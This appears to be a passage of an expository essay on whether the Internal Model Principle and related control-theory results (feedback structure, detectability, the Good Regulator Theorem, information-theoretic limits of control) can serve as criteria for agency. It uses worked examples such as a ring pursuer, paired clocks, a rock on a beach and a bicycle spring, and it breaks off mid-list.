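# Criteria for Agency in Controlled Systems, Beyond Feedback Structure and Detectability

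## What feedback structure and detectability establish

An agent, in the broad sense shared by control theory, biology and artificial intelligence, is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts so that certain outcomes come about. People and animals are the standard examples, thermostats are disputed, and rocks are not agents on most accounts. This definition covers a system's behaviour but not the internal process that produces it. For example, a system could keep a ship on course by consulting a chart and comparing routes, or by following a long list of fixed responses to compass readings.

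Researchers in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, have long asked whether good control requires any particular machinery. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby offered a general answer, the Good Regulator Theorem, with the slogan that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". The Internal Model Principle, which control theorists developed in the same decade, is a similar but more rigorous result. It states that a controller that regulates perfectly and meets two further conditions, feedback structure and detectability, must mirror the dynamics of its environment. Clocks, springs and rocks can also meet these conditions, so meeting them cannot be what makes a system an agent, and researchers have proposed several stricter tests. How much these tests need to add depends on what the original theorem already proves.

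### The agent-like structure problem

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, Wentworth (2022) asks for a theorem about systems that robustly steer far-away parts of the world into a small portion of the states they could occupy. The theorem would show that such a system very probably contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching one as the system becomes larger or steers more powerfully.

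That claim depends on the word "robustly". Readers of the post proposed two examples of systems that steer without planning, a pathogen that sets a whole population coughing and a computer that runs an automated exploit to take over machines across the internet. The reply was that immune systems adapt and programmers patch software, after which the pathogen and the exploit stop working. Natural selection is harder to dismiss, because an evolving species does adapt, and it is not obvious where its world model or planning would be.

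In the conclusion, Wentworth uses "search process" to mean any part of a system that takes in a goal or problem, from a fairly broad range, and returns a plan. It need not try out every action in turn. A world model is a part that takes in observations and answers queries from the search process, though the form of those queries remains open. Both must be modules, meaning that almost all information exchanged between the module and everything else passes through this narrow interface. Wentworth therefore gives no credit to a result that shows only that a system behaves as if it had these parts.

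One commenter doubted that even a system that plans must contain the modules. He proposed an algorithm that draws a new sample of candidate world models each round, weights each by its fit to the data, and adjusts the plan slightly for each. In the long run it should reach the same plan as an agent with a separate world model, without ever holding a finished world model in memory. The commenter added that the most efficient version of the algorithm might have to separate the world model from the plan. If so, a theorem of the kind Wentworth wants would hold for efficient systems but not for all systems.

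Such a theorem would be a selection theorem, a result that lets us infer a system's internal structure from how well it performs. In *Seven ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, Harwood (2025) asked whether the principle could serve as one. It looked promising because a regulator that keeps conditions within a target resembles an optimiser, and a controller that must contain a dynamic model of its environment sounds like a system with a world model. That would establish the world-model half of Wentworth's conclusion, but not search.

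The Internal Model Principle also improves on the Good Regulator Theorem, which counts a regulator as a model if its state is any function of the environment's state. Thobani's *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* describes a golf green that slopes so that the ball always ends up in the hole. A putter fixed at 63 degrees is then a perfect regulator, and because a constant is a function of anything, the putter counts as a model of where the hole is. The Internal Model Principle rules this out when the environment varies, because it requires different environment states to correspond to different controller states, and this correspondence to persist as both change.

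### The setting

Wonham (1976) proved the abstract form of the principle, and Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, restated it with nothing beyond sets and functions. An earlier version, by Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, covers linear systems. The usual picture has three parts. The environment, which control theorists call the exosystem, produces a signal to track or a disturbance to cancel. The plant is the thing under control, and the controller drives the plant. In a chemical works the weather might be the environment, the vessels the plant, and the controller a device that switches heaters and coolers. The proof makes no use of the line between plant and environment, so it is simpler to count everything outside the controller as environment. The rest of the apparatus is short:

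- X is the set of joint states, each of which specifies the condition of the controller and of the environment together.
- α is the rule that takes each joint state to the next. It is deterministic, and time runs in steps.
- γ reads off the controller's state from the joint state.
- K, the good set, contains the joint states that count as successful regulation.
- X⁺ is an invariant subset of K: if x is in X⁺, then so is α(x).

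K and X⁺ can differ because a joint state in K may leave it at the next step, as a swinging pendulum passes through the vertical. Regulation achieves lasting success only when the joint state is in X⁺. The scheme does not represent actions separately because α already includes whatever the controller and environment do to each other.

### Feedback structure

Feedback structure is the following condition:

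If x and y are in K and γ(x) = γ(y), then γ(α(x)) = γ(α(y)).

While the joint state is good, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. The name "feedback structure" is confusing, since a controller that ignores its surroundings seems to do the opposite of feedback. The name comes from the engineering diagram behind the theorem, in which a device compares the plant's output with a reference signal and the difference, the error, drives the controller. Inside K the error is zero, so nothing from outside drives the controller. Wonham's familiar example is the integrator in a standard industrial controller, which adds up past errors and outputs the sum. When the error is zero the sum stays constant, as a constant reference requires.

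The feedback in "feedback structure" thus happens outside K, where the condition imposes no requirement. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, describe a controller that works in a closed loop outside the target set, responding to the plant, and in an open loop inside it. They regard this as a strong assumption and give a simple case that violates it. If the target includes a margin for error and the plant is subject to noise, the controller has to react to the noise to stay inside the margin, so it is not running by itself even inside the target set.

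This seriously limits feedback structure as a criterion of agency. A test built on it would wrongly exclude the noisy regulator, which does its job even though that job is arguably harder than the noiseless regulator's. Harwood makes a related point about ordinary control systems, in which the error becomes small but never reaches zero. One could treat small errors as zero, but he doubts that this works for every system, since small errors compound in some of them. Randomness in the environment is a worse problem, because a deterministic controller that receives no input cannot stay matched to an environment that changes partly by chance.

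### Detectability

Write αⁿ for α applied n times. Detectability is then this condition:

If x and y are in X⁺ and x ≠ y, then γ(αⁿ(x)) ≠ γ(αⁿ(y)) for some n ≥ 0.

Different joint states must eventually show up as different controller states. Someone who knew α and γ and watched only the controller for long enough could work out which joint state in X⁺ the system started from.

Wonham's detectability condition is closer to what linear control theory calls observability. A linear system is observable if its outputs determine its starting state, and detectable, a weaker property, if whatever the outputs fail to reveal dies away. Wonham's condition requires the starting state to be fully recoverable within X⁺, and he explains it as "local observability" on an invariant subspace. The term "detectability" fits better when applied to the whole of X, because states outside X⁺ may be indistinguishable,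 but a system that settles into X⁺ leaves them behind.

Detectability is less demanding than it looks, because one can usually obtain it by relabeling the environment's states. For example, suppose a robot walks along the integers, one unit to the right at each step, and its controller registers only whether the robot's position is even or odd. Feedback structure holds because the controller alternates between two states without needing input. Detectability fails because positions 2 and 4 produce the same sequence of controller states forever. But if the environment is coarse-grained so that all even positions count as one state and all odd positions as another, detectability holds, even though the robot and the controller are unchanged.

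More generally, Wonham notes that one could drop the detectability requirement by replacing the environment with its "observable factor", which is what remains after merging the states that the controller cannot distinguish. If the controller has only one state, the whole environment merges into a single state, which the controller then models perfectly. Detectability therefore constrains the level of description at which one compares controller and environment, and requires little of the controller as a physical system.

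### The proof

The two conditions seem to conflict, because detectability makes the controller's states depend on what the environment is doing, while feedback structure cuts the controller off from the environment. Thobani reconciles them by looking at the order of events, an argument the proof makes exact. While regulation is still imperfect, the error signals are not zero and carry information into the controller. Once the errors vanish, the controller can use only the information it already has.

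Suppose x and y are in X⁺ and have the same controller state, γ(x) = γ(y). Both are in K, so feedback structure implies γ(α(x)) = γ(α(y)). Because X⁺ is invariant, α(x) and α(y) are also in X⁺, and therefore in K, so we can repeat the step to get γ(αⁿ(x)) = γ(αⁿ(y)) for every n. Detectability then implies x = y. Hence γ is one to one on X⁺, so each controller state that occurs there belongs to exactly one joint state.

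The argument depends on K being invariant under α. If α could carry x and y out of K, feedback structure would no longer apply to them, and their controller states might stop agreeing at any point.

Feedback structure also gives the controller a rule of its own. For a controller state w that occurs in K, pick any x in K with γ(x) = w, and let ᾱ(w) be γ(α(x)). By feedback structure the choice of x makes no difference. For every x in K it follows that

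ᾱ(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)).

Letting the joint system move one step and then reading off the controller's state gives the same result as reading off the controller's state first and then letting it move one step by its own rule. Because γ is also one-to-one on X⁺, the controller's states there are a relabelling of the joint states that preserves the dynamics.

Thobani observes that the controller's self-contained rule restates the feedback assumption, so the theorem's real result is the one-to-one match. On an invariant set, this match is equivalent to feedback structure and detectability together. If γ is one to one on X⁺, then two states there with the same controller state are the same state, so feedback structure holds trivially on X⁺. Different states also have different controller states from the start, so detectability holds too. The theorem can still be useful, since an engineer may have separate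 grounds for believing that a real regulator meets each condition. But the fact that a system satisfies the conclusion tells us no more about its agency than the conditions already do.

### A pursuer on a ring

A small example makes the conditions easy to check. Number five squares in a ring from 0 to 4. A target moves one square forward at each step, going from 4 back to 0. A pursuer, which is the controller here, moves one square forward if it shares a square with the target and otherwise waits. Write the joint state as (i, j), with the target's square first. Counting modulo 5,

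α(i, j) = (i + 1, j + 1) if i = j, and α(i, j) = (i + 1, j) if i ≠ j.

The map γ returns j. There are 25 joint states, and the good set K consists of the five in which i = j.

The system moves from (i, i) to (i + 1, i + 1), which is also in K, so K is invariant and can serve as X⁺. Feedback structure holds because only one state in K has the pursuer on any given square, so there are no two different states to compare. Detectability holds because any two different states in K have the pursuer on different squares at n = 0. As the theorem requires, γ is one to one on K. The pursuer's own rule is ᾱ(j) = j + 1, the same as the target's.

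All this follows fairly directly from defining success as "same square", which built the match into K. The other twenty states are more instructive. The table follows five starts with the pursuer on square 2.

| Start (target, pursuer) | Steps until they meet | Pursuer's first six squares |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 0 | 2, 3, 4, 0, 1, 2 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2, 2, 3, 4, 0, 1 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 2, 2, 2, 3, 4, 0 |
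| (4, 2) | 3 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 4 |
| (3, 2) | 4 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3 |

From (2, 2) the pursuer moves to square 3, and from (1, 2) it stays on square 2. The same controller state has two different successors, so feedback structure fails on X as a whole. Detectability holds for all 25 states, because an observer can infer the pursuer's square from the first entry in the sequence and the target's starting square from the length of the wait. But γ is not one to one on X, since it maps 25 joint states to five squares. When detectability holds without feedback structure, an observer can reconstruct the environment from the controller's history, but the controller's present state may reveal very little about it.

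On the ring, the pursuer's square also matches the target's square one to one, which is what people usually mean when they say that a controller models its environment. The two conditions alone do not guarantee this match. If the pursuer also has a lamp that goes on and off at alternate steps, whatever else happens, its state consists of a square and a lamp setting, and the invariant set has ten members. Both conditions still hold, but each target position corresponds to two controller states.

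Wonham excludes such cases by assuming internal stability, which in his version means that the system always settles into a set where each state of the environment fixes the entire joint state. He compares the environment to an orchestra, and the controller and plant to "an attentive but passive audience". Baltieri and colleagues find it hard to motivate the requirement that the environment's state fix the joint state, so they split the theorem into a version with it and a version without it. The controller models the environment only in the version with the requirement. In the other, it models the whole settled system, including itself, in a looser sense of "model" that allows detail to be lost. The requirement is awkward for a theory of agents because most agents' internal states contain more than a copy of their surroundings.

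A model in this sense is also weaker than the one Wentworth asks for. As Baltieri and colleagues point out, it is a map between two systems, and that map is part of an engineer's outside description. It need not correspond to any mechanism in the controller. The pursuer on the ring, whose whole state is the square it stands on, has no module that takes in observations and that a planner could query.

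### What the theorem leaves unsaid

The conclusion applies only to states in X⁺. It does not explain how the system got there, which most accounts of optimisation treat as more important. Wonham assumes, rather than proves, that every starting state leads into X⁺ after finitely many steps, but the proof above does not use this assumption. Harwood objects that optimisation is precisely the movement from bad states to good ones, and that a system steering the world out of bad states would presumably need to model them too. Wonham himself describes the principle only as a crude representation of a primitive "intelligence", with adaptation and learning still to be investigated.

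The ring shows how little the theorem constrains what happens outside the good set. If the pursuer instead moves one square forward at every step, wherever the target is, the five states in K behave exactly as before. K is still invariant, feedback structure and detectability still hold on it, and the pursuer's rule is still a copy of the target's. But a pursuer that starts one square behind now stays one square behind forever. The original pursuer reaches the target within four steps from any of the 25 starting states, while the new one is on the target's square only if it starts there.

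The second pursuer also never receives any input from the target, so it is hardly pursuing anything. Neither pursuer affects the target's path. Harwood traces this to the form of α, which can describe a controller that acts on its environment, one that only responds to it, or one that has no connection with it. The conditions cannot distinguish the two pursuers because they apply only within K, where the pursuers are identical.

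## Systems that meet both conditions without controlling anything

Ordinary objects also meet the two conditions, including several that nobody would call controllers. The point therefore does not depend on the second pursuer, which may seem artificial.

### Clocks and new names

Harwood's simplest case is a pair of accurate clocks, one in Aberystwyth and one in Brighton. The Aberystwyth clock is the controller, the Brighton clock is the environment, and each shows only the hour, from 0 to 11. The joint state is (i, j), where i is the hour on the Brighton clock and j is the hour on the Aberystwyth clock. Then α(i, j) = (i + 1, j + 1), modulo 12, and γ returns j. K is the set of twelve states in which the clocks agree.

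K is invariant because clocks that agree now will still agree an hour later. Feedback structure holds because the Aberystwyth clock never responds to anything outside itself. Detectability holds because, within K, one clock's reading gives the other's. By the theorem, the Aberystwyth clock contains a model of the Brighton clock. If we swap the labels, the Brighton clock also contains a model of the Aberystwyth clock. Moving the hands in Brighton would show that the clocks have no connection, but the conditions cover only what happens when α runs undisturbed.

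The clocks need not agree. If the Brighton clock is five hours fast, it stays five hours fast, and we can instead declare the twelve joint states with that difference good. The 144 joint states divide into twelve such sets, one for each possible difference, and any of them can serve as K. A combination of two sets cannot, because each Aberystwyth reading would then go with two Brighton readings that no later reading could distinguish, and detectability would fail.

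A single object can meet both conditions. A traffic light goes from red to green to amber and back to red. Let γ give each colour its French name, and let K contain all three colours. No two colours share a name, so both conditions hold, and the "controller" that models the traffic light is a list of French words. Any one-to-one map also works, so every deterministic system contains a model of itself with its states renamed.

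### The rock on the beach

Thobani's rock is at least a physical object, and it gets part of its state from its environment. A wave hits the beach every hour, alternating between HIGH and LOW. A HIGH first wave throws the rock up the beach, out of reach of all later waves, while a LOW one drags it down to the seabed, where it stays. The rock is also radioactive, and its steadily falling activity serves as a clock. In Thobani's version, the clock never returns to an earlier state. In Harwood's retelling, the clock shows only whether an even or odd number of hours has passed, so the rock has four states.

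| Rock's state | Wave at that hour | Rock's next state | Merged state |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVEN, BEACH | HIGH | ODD, BEACH | P |
| ODD, BEACH | LOW | EVEN, BEACH | Q |
| EVEN, SEABED | LOW | ODD, SEABED | Q |
| ODD, SEABED | HIGH | EVEN, SEABED | P |

Let the good set be the four combinations of rock and wave in the table. Feedback structure holds because each rock state has only one successor. Detectability holds because the rock's state immediately determines the wave. Each kind of wave goes with two rock states, just as each target position on the ring went with two lamp settings, so the match between rock and waves is not yet one to one.

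Coarse-graining removes the surplus by merging the two rock states that accompany a HIGH wave into P and the two that accompany a LOW wave into Q. The rock then alternates between P and Q exactly as the waves alternate between HIGH and LOW. Only two joint states remain, and the wave determines which one the system is in, so the rock meets even the requirement Wonham used to exclude cases like the lamp.

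The rock also has the history we would expect of a regulator. Before the first wave it lies at the waterline, and where it goes next depends on the wave. Afterwards its state evolves without outside input, as an engineer's controller does once the error has reached zero.

### Who decides which states are good

The rock trivially satisfies the assumption of successful regulation. All four joint states are good only because we defined them as good, so no wave could have made the rock fail. The theorem requires only that K contain an invariant set, and the full set X is always invariant. We can therefore always choose K = X, which makes regulation perfect by definition.

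Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, accept this as a general feature of regulation. On their definition, an agent is a good regulator if the good set contains any non-empty invariant set. They regard the dynamics as a physical fact about the system, but the good set as something an observer imposes, perhaps based on a robot designer's specification or a biologist's hypothesis about what an organism evolved to do. Apart from a modelling convention, their definition treats agent and environment alike, so it would be equally correct to say the waves regulate the rock.

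Allowing only good sets that somebody cares about would exclude some silly examples, but not the clocks. Railway companies care whether clocks in different towns agree, and these clocks do, although neither causes the agreement.

### A spring that follows the ground

The clocks have no causal contact with each other, and the rock loses contact with the waves after the first one. One might suspect that contact is all they lack. Thobani's other example, a bicycle with a suspension spring, has contact at every moment. The environment is the ground under the front wheel, the plant is the frame and the controller is the spring. The ground's state is its height H together with ΔH, the change in height at the next step. The spring's state is its length and the change in its length. Different heights put different forces on the spring and so give it different lengths. Thobani counts the system as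 being in a good state when the bicycle is level, which happens exactly when the ground is level. He also stipulates how the ground changes:

H(t + 1) = H(t) + ΔH(t)

ΔH(t + 1) = ΔH(t)/2 if |ΔH(t)| ≥ 0.1, and 0 otherwise.

If the ground's first rise is 0.8, the next are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and the ground is flat after that. The force on the spring is constant on flat ground, so the spring's next state depends only on its present state. Different heights also leave the spring at different lengths, so both conditions hold. But the bicycle becomes level because the ground does, and a bicycle with a rigid fork would become level at the same moment.

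Thobani does not regard the spring as a model of the ground, partly because it cannot stand in for the ground when the two are apart. If the rider lifts the front wheel, the spring's length no longer corresponds to the height of the ground.

One could respond by strengthening feedback structure to require that the environment have no causal effect on the controller while regulation is perfect. The spring then fails the condition, because the ground holds it at its length. Thobani replies that people who cite the principle in neuroscience or robotics would then have to check whether their own systems are insulated in this way, which they have generally not done. A brain that keeps looking at the world while regulating its dealings with it would presumably not qualify. His more serious objection is that the stronger condition still admits the rock. It also admits the clocks, so it excludes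 systems that keep sensing their surroundings while admitting ones that do not.

### A clock and a trace

Insulated examples are also easy to produce. Thobani gives a recipe that works for any environment whose present state fixes its next one. The controller needs two parts:

- a clock, whose state i is different at every moment;
- a trace, whose state j records the environment's starting state and never changes afterwards. Different starting states leave different traces.

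The pair (i, j) determines the environment's present state, because i gives the time, j gives the starting state, and the environment's rule determines each later state from the one before. The recipe then merges controller states that occur with the same environment state, so each merged state corresponds to exactly one environment state. The merged controller therefore has a rule for its next state that matches the environment's rule.

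For example, a farmer repeats a three-year rotation of wheat, barley and fallow. One year, somebody carves a W, B or F into a nearby oak to record the state of the field. The oak adds one growth ring a year, so the number of rings since the carving is the number of years that have passed. The merged state for wheat contains a W with 0, 3, 6, ... rings, a B with 2, 5, 8, ... rings, and an F with 1, 4, 7, ... rings. By the standard of the Internal Model Principle, the oak models the crop rotation for as long as it lives.

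The recipe adapts an argument from the philosophy of mind. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a finite number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. For example, one such automaton alternates between states A and B. If we label a rock's physical condition A in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes after 12:00 and B in the other three, the rock goes through the automaton's sequence, ABABABA, by 12:07. On this argument, rocks have minds if having a mind only requires implementing the right automaton.

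Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objected that Putnam had matched only a single run. A genuine implementation must also make the right transitions from states it never enters, and do so reliably if its surroundings change a little. But Chalmers found that Putnam could meet this objection with two modest additions: a clock that goes through its states whatever happens around it, and a dial that stays wherever someone sets it, as a mark on a rock does. Any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton that takes no input. Thobani's recipe uses the same clock and lets the environment set the dial, which ensures detectability.

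Chalmers concluded that automata without input are too simple to describe a mind. Each state has only one successor, so every sequence of states ends in a loop, and a clock with a dial can reproduce any such sequence. With inputs, a state can have several successors. Chalmers's point fits the Internal Model Principle closely, because feedback structure makes the controller an automaton without input throughout the good set. The theorem therefore applies only where a clock and a trace can imitate the controller.

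Adding inputs makes imitation harder but doesn't prevent it. Chalmers shows that an object with a dial and a complete record of its past inputs implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour, however complex the automaton's internal workings. For example, such an object that always outputs zero would implement a program that tests whether numbers are prime and outputs zero either way. To avoid this, he requires the automaton's states to have separate parts, each corresponding to a distinct region of the physical system. This requirement is close to Wentworth's insistence on modules.

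### Restricting the coarse-graining

Merging is the most suspicious step in the recipe, since the oak's states seem to share nothing except the crop that accompanies them. One could forbid such groupings as unnatural, but Chalmers considers the same complaint against Putnam and finds it hard to make precise, because no objective line seems to separate natural from unnatural states.

Thobani's more practical test is whether someone could use the rock to predict the waves. They would have to recognise the rock's merged states without looking at the waves. Because Thobani's clock never repeats, each merged state is an infinite list of clock readings and locations, which nobody could store. The list would be usable only if its members shared some other property, and Thobani sees no reason to expect that in general.

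In his own example, though, they do share one. The rock is in state P if it is on the beach and the number of hours is even, or if it is on the seabed and the number is odd. Anyone who knows when the first wave came can check this with a Geiger counter, without seeing the waves. The oak's crop can be worked out just as easily from the carved letter and the remainder when the number of rings is divided by three. A deterministic environment with finitely many states always ends up in a loop, so a finite rule of this kind always exists. Banning groupings that can be identified only by looking at the environment would therefore not exclude the rock or the oak.

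A stricter rule would allow two controller states to merge only if they have the same future. In the comments on *The Internal Model Principle*, his exposition of the theorem, Harwood is inclined to count two controller states as one if they lead to the same joint state and behave identically from then on. A rock on the beach and a rock on the seabed never have the same future, so this rule would exclude P and Q. The rock would lose its one-to-one match with the waves, but it would still satisfy feedback structure and detectability, which held before any merging. The clocks would be unaffected because they never needed merging.

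### Accepting trivial models

The condition in the Good Regulator Theorem is even easier to meet. The theorem concerns a system S, a regulator R and an outcome Z that depends on both. In the proof, Conant and Ashby count R as good if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable a variable is, and it is zero if the variable always has the same value. They then take the good regulator that is most predictable from S and show that its state is a function of the state of S. A good regulator may respond to the same state of S in several ways, but these responses must all lead to the same outcome, so keeping only one of them does not change the outcome.

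This shows that some good regulator is a function of S, which is a weaker claim than the slogan that every good regulator must be a model. On Thobani's sloping green, a golfer who rolls dice to pick an angle between 60 and 120 degrees is a perfect regulator, but her angle is not a function of where the hole is. The theorem applies only to golfers like the one who holds the putter at 63 degrees. Low entropy also doesn't guarantee success. On an ordinary green, the outcome is as predictable for a player who always misses as for one who never misses.

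Even the fixed putter passes the Internal Model Principle if one merges all the hole positions into a single state. Virgo and colleagues think any theorem of this kind has to account for such cases, and theirs does so by allowing trivial models. They prove that an observer can interpret any good regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. The belief for each regulator state is the set of environment states that can occur with it while regulation succeeds. A doorstop, whose single state gives it a "belief" that never changes, therefore counts as having a model, as does a detective whose beliefs change as each clue eliminates suspects. Virgo and colleagues advise against taking the doorstop's model very seriously, but they leave open how to measure the difference between the two.

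One could accept the Internal Model Principle in the same spirit, as a definition of "internal model". Since the one-to-one match is equivalent to the two conditions on an invariant set, one can assume the match directly and drop K:

If γ is one-to-one on an invariant set X⁺, then exactly one rule ᾱ on the controller states in γ(X⁺) satisfies ᾱ(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)) for every x in X⁺.

The earlier construction of ᾱ proves this, since each controller state now belongs to only one x. In this form, the principle means only that renaming a system's states does not change how the system moves.

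One reader of *The Internal Model Principle* complained that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion. Harwood replied that this was about right, and that Wonham is interested in the claim that the assumptions hold for real controllers doing their job. This is a reasonable defence of the linear version, which describes devices that engineers build, such as the integrator, but it is less convincing for the abstract version. *Distilling the Internal Model Principle Part II*, which works through the pursuer on the ring, includes a request for non-trivial examples because they are hard to find. If the principle is treated as a definition, it cannot be false, but it makes internal models so common that finding one is hardly evidence of agency.

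### Harwood's seven missing features

Harwood lists seven changes that might turn the principle into a selection theorem for agents. He presents them as a speculative research agenda and acknowledges that they overlap.

1. Let the controller keep responding to its environment while the system is in a good state.
2. Require changes in the world to cause changes in the controller's model of it.
3. Make the conditions harder to meet, so that systems like the rock fail them.
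4. Require the model to cover bad states of the world as well as good ones.
5. Include optimisation, the movement from worse states to better ones.
6. Allow the environment to change partly by chance.
7. Represent the controller's actions explicitly.

The third item is the aim, and the others are ways of achieving it. Randomness alone would exclude the rock, because two HIGH waves in a row would put it permanently out of step. The bicycle spring would keep up with random terrain, since the ground moves it at every step, but in Thobani's example the spring doesn't affect whether the bicycle is level.

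## Causal influence between controller and environment

Two of Harwood's proposed changes concern causation. One requires the environment to affect the controller, and the other requires the controller to act on the environment. A system can meet either requirement without the other, and testing for them means interfering with the system.

### Sensing and acting

Write each joint state as a pair (e, w), where e is the environment's state and w is the controller's. Let ε read off the environment's state, as γ reads off the controller's. An intervention replaces one member of the pair and leaves the other alone. The two requirements are then:

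- Sensing: changing the environment changes the controller. For some w and some e ≠ e′, γ(αⁿ(e, w)) ≠ γ(αⁿ(e′, w)) at some n ≥ 1.
- Acting: changing the controller changes the environment. For some e and some w ≠ w′, ε(αⁿ(e, w)) ≠ ε(αⁿ(e, w′)) at some n ≥ 1.

Sensing resembles detectability and differs mainly in where it applies. The Internal Model Principle requires detectability only on X⁺, where γ is one to one. A change to the environment alone therefore always takes the joint state out of X⁺, to states the condition doesn't cover. If somebody moves the Brighton clock's hands from 3 to 4, the Aberystwyth clock goes on showing the hours it would have shown anyway. Merging the environment states that make no difference to the controller wouldn't make this a case of sensing, because it would merge all twelve Brighton hours into one and leave nothing to intervene on.

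| System | Sensing | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Two clocks | No | No |
| Rock, after the first wave | No | No |
| Bicycle spring | Yes | Yes |
| Pursuer that waits for the target | Yes | No |
| Pursuer that always moves | No | No |

The rock passes the sensing test at the first wave but fails it from then on, and it never affects the waves.

The spring's length follows the ground, and squeezing the spring makes the front of the frame drop. The frame is outside the controller, so it counts as part of the environment. Requiring both sensing and acting therefore wrongly counts the spring as an agent, along with a boulder in a river, which diverts the water and is worn down by it. The requirement excludes things that have no contact with their surroundings, but not things that merely have contact.

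They also wrongly exclude the pursuer that waits. It catches the target from any starting point but doesn't affect the target's path, just as a telescope that follows a star doesn't affect the star. One remedy is to redraw the boundary so that only the circuit that controls when the pursuer moves counts as the controller. The pursuer's body then belongs to the environment, and changing the circuit's state changes where the body goes. The acting test then gives the right answer, but only with the right choice of boundary.

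Both definitions compare two runs of a deterministic system. In a noisy system, two runs may differ by chance, so *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil, 2026) randomises the intervention. A fair coin determines whether one binary cell on one side of the boundary is flipped. The score is the mutual information between the coin and a later state on the other side, which is the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If the recipient is binary and deterministic, the score is 1 when the flip changes it and 0 when it does not. If a second, hidden coin also flips the recipient half the time, the score is 0 because the recipient's state no longer indicates whether the intervention took place.

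The experimenter's coin toss matters because two systems can share information without influencing each other. Two clocks that start together at a random hour share log₂ 12 ≈ 3.58 bits of mutual information, but this falls to zero if the experimenter sets one of them at random. LuValle and colleagues make the same distinction for transfer entropy. It measures how much the environment's present state improves a prediction of the system's next state once the system's own past is known, and such an improvement does not in general establish causation.

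Averaging can also mislead, because a score that multiplies the average influence in each direction can be positive even if influence never runs both ways in the same situation. This happens if, in half of all situations, a system influences its environment without being open to influence, and in the other half the reverse holds. LuValle and colleagues also construct two controllers with identical information scores and opposite outcomes. They therefore treat causal information as insufficient for regulation, and as necessary only where disturbances are unpredictable, call for different responses and have no other causal route to the output.

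### How much control requires sensing

An older theorem puts a number on this. In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared closed-loop controllers, whose actions depend on the state of the thing they control, with open-loop or blind ones, whose actions do not. They measured control by the entropy it removes. If X is the state of the controlled system before the action and X′ its state afterwards, the controller removes H(X) − H(X′) bits, where

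H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Let C be the controller's state, which determines its action. The theorem is

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ M + I(X; C).

Here M is the most entropy that a blind controller can remove, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between system and controller before the action. Each bit of information the controller has about the system therefore allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

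The proof in Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, treats a sensing controller as a collection of blind ones:

1. Suppose the controller is in state c. It now applies one fixed action to a system whose distribution is p(x | c), which is what a blind controller facing that distribution would do. So H(X′ | c) ≥ H(X | c) − M.
2. Averaging over the controller's states gives H(X′ | C) ≥ H(X | C) − M.
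3. Ignoring C cannot make X′ more predictable, so H(X′) ≥ H(X′ | C).
4. Hence H(X) − H(X′) ≤ H(X) − H(X | C) + M, and H(X) − H(X | C) is I(X; C).

M has to be the maximum over every starting distribution because of the first step. Once the controller has taken a reading, it faces a different distribution, and a fixed action may remove more entropy from that distribution than from the original one.

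Suppose a controller can either leave or flip a single fair bit. Without observing the bit, it can't remove any entropy with either action, since a fair bit is still fair after a flip, so M = 0. With a perfect sensor, the controller flips the bit when it is 1 and leaves it when it is 0. The bit always ends at 0, so the controller has removed 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information.

Now let the sensor be wrong 10% of the time. The bit ends at 1 whenever the sensor errs, so the remaining entropy is

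H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469.

The controller removes 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bit. The mutual information between the bit and the reading is also 0.531 bit, so this controller removes as much as the theorem allows.

The controller does worse if the bit is already fairly predictable. Suppose the bit is 1 only a tenth of the time. Its entropy starts at 0.469 bits and ends there too, because the final value still depends only on whether the sensor erred. The sensor supplies about 0.21 bits of information, but the controller removes no entropy with it.

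Suppose the controller also has a third action, "reset to 0", which sends both values to 0. A blind controller that always resets removes the full 1 bit without sensing anything. M is now 1, so the theorem holds, but the final result is the same as that of a controller with a perfect sensor. We therefore need to know which actions were available before we can infer sensing from success. If a controller removes more entropy than any of its actions could remove blind, it must have had information about the system at least equal to the difference.

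We can draw this inference for chaotic systems. Touchette and Lloyd study the logistic map, x → rx(1 − x), with a controller that can only change r slightly. Each permitted setting stretches small intervals of x by an average factor of 2^λ per step, with λ > 0, so every blind action adds entropy and M is negative. To hold x within an interval, the controller must gather at least λ bits per step, using the smallest λ available. For example, if intervals double at each step, it has to measure which half of the interval x is in. In a simulation with r = 3.7825, a controller that adjusted r according to the measured position held x near 0.7355 from step 50 to step 150. The chaotic motion resumed as soon as the control stopped.

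Even here the theorem establishes only a correlation between controller and system, which may have any source. A street lamp on a timer keeps the street lit at night because the timer's state matches the daylight, but the lamp doesn't sense light. Entropy also doesn't depend on which outcome becomes certain. In the one-bit example, a sensor that is always wrong is as informative as a perfect one, but with it the controller drives the bit to 1 every time. Touchette and Lloyd present the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite of control, not the whole of it. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis from entropy to more general convex costs.

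### Scrambling the correlation

The biased bit is an example of information that does a controller no good. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use this idea to separate mere correlation from what they call semantic information, the part of a system's information about its environment that it needs in order to go on existing. Their test has four steps:

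1. Start with a joint distribution p(x₀, y₀) over the states of the system and its environment.
2. Scramble it by replacing it with p(x₀)p(y₀). Each state of the system is as common as before, and so is each state of the environment, but one no longer tells us anything about the other.
3. Let both versions run for a time τ under the same dynamics.
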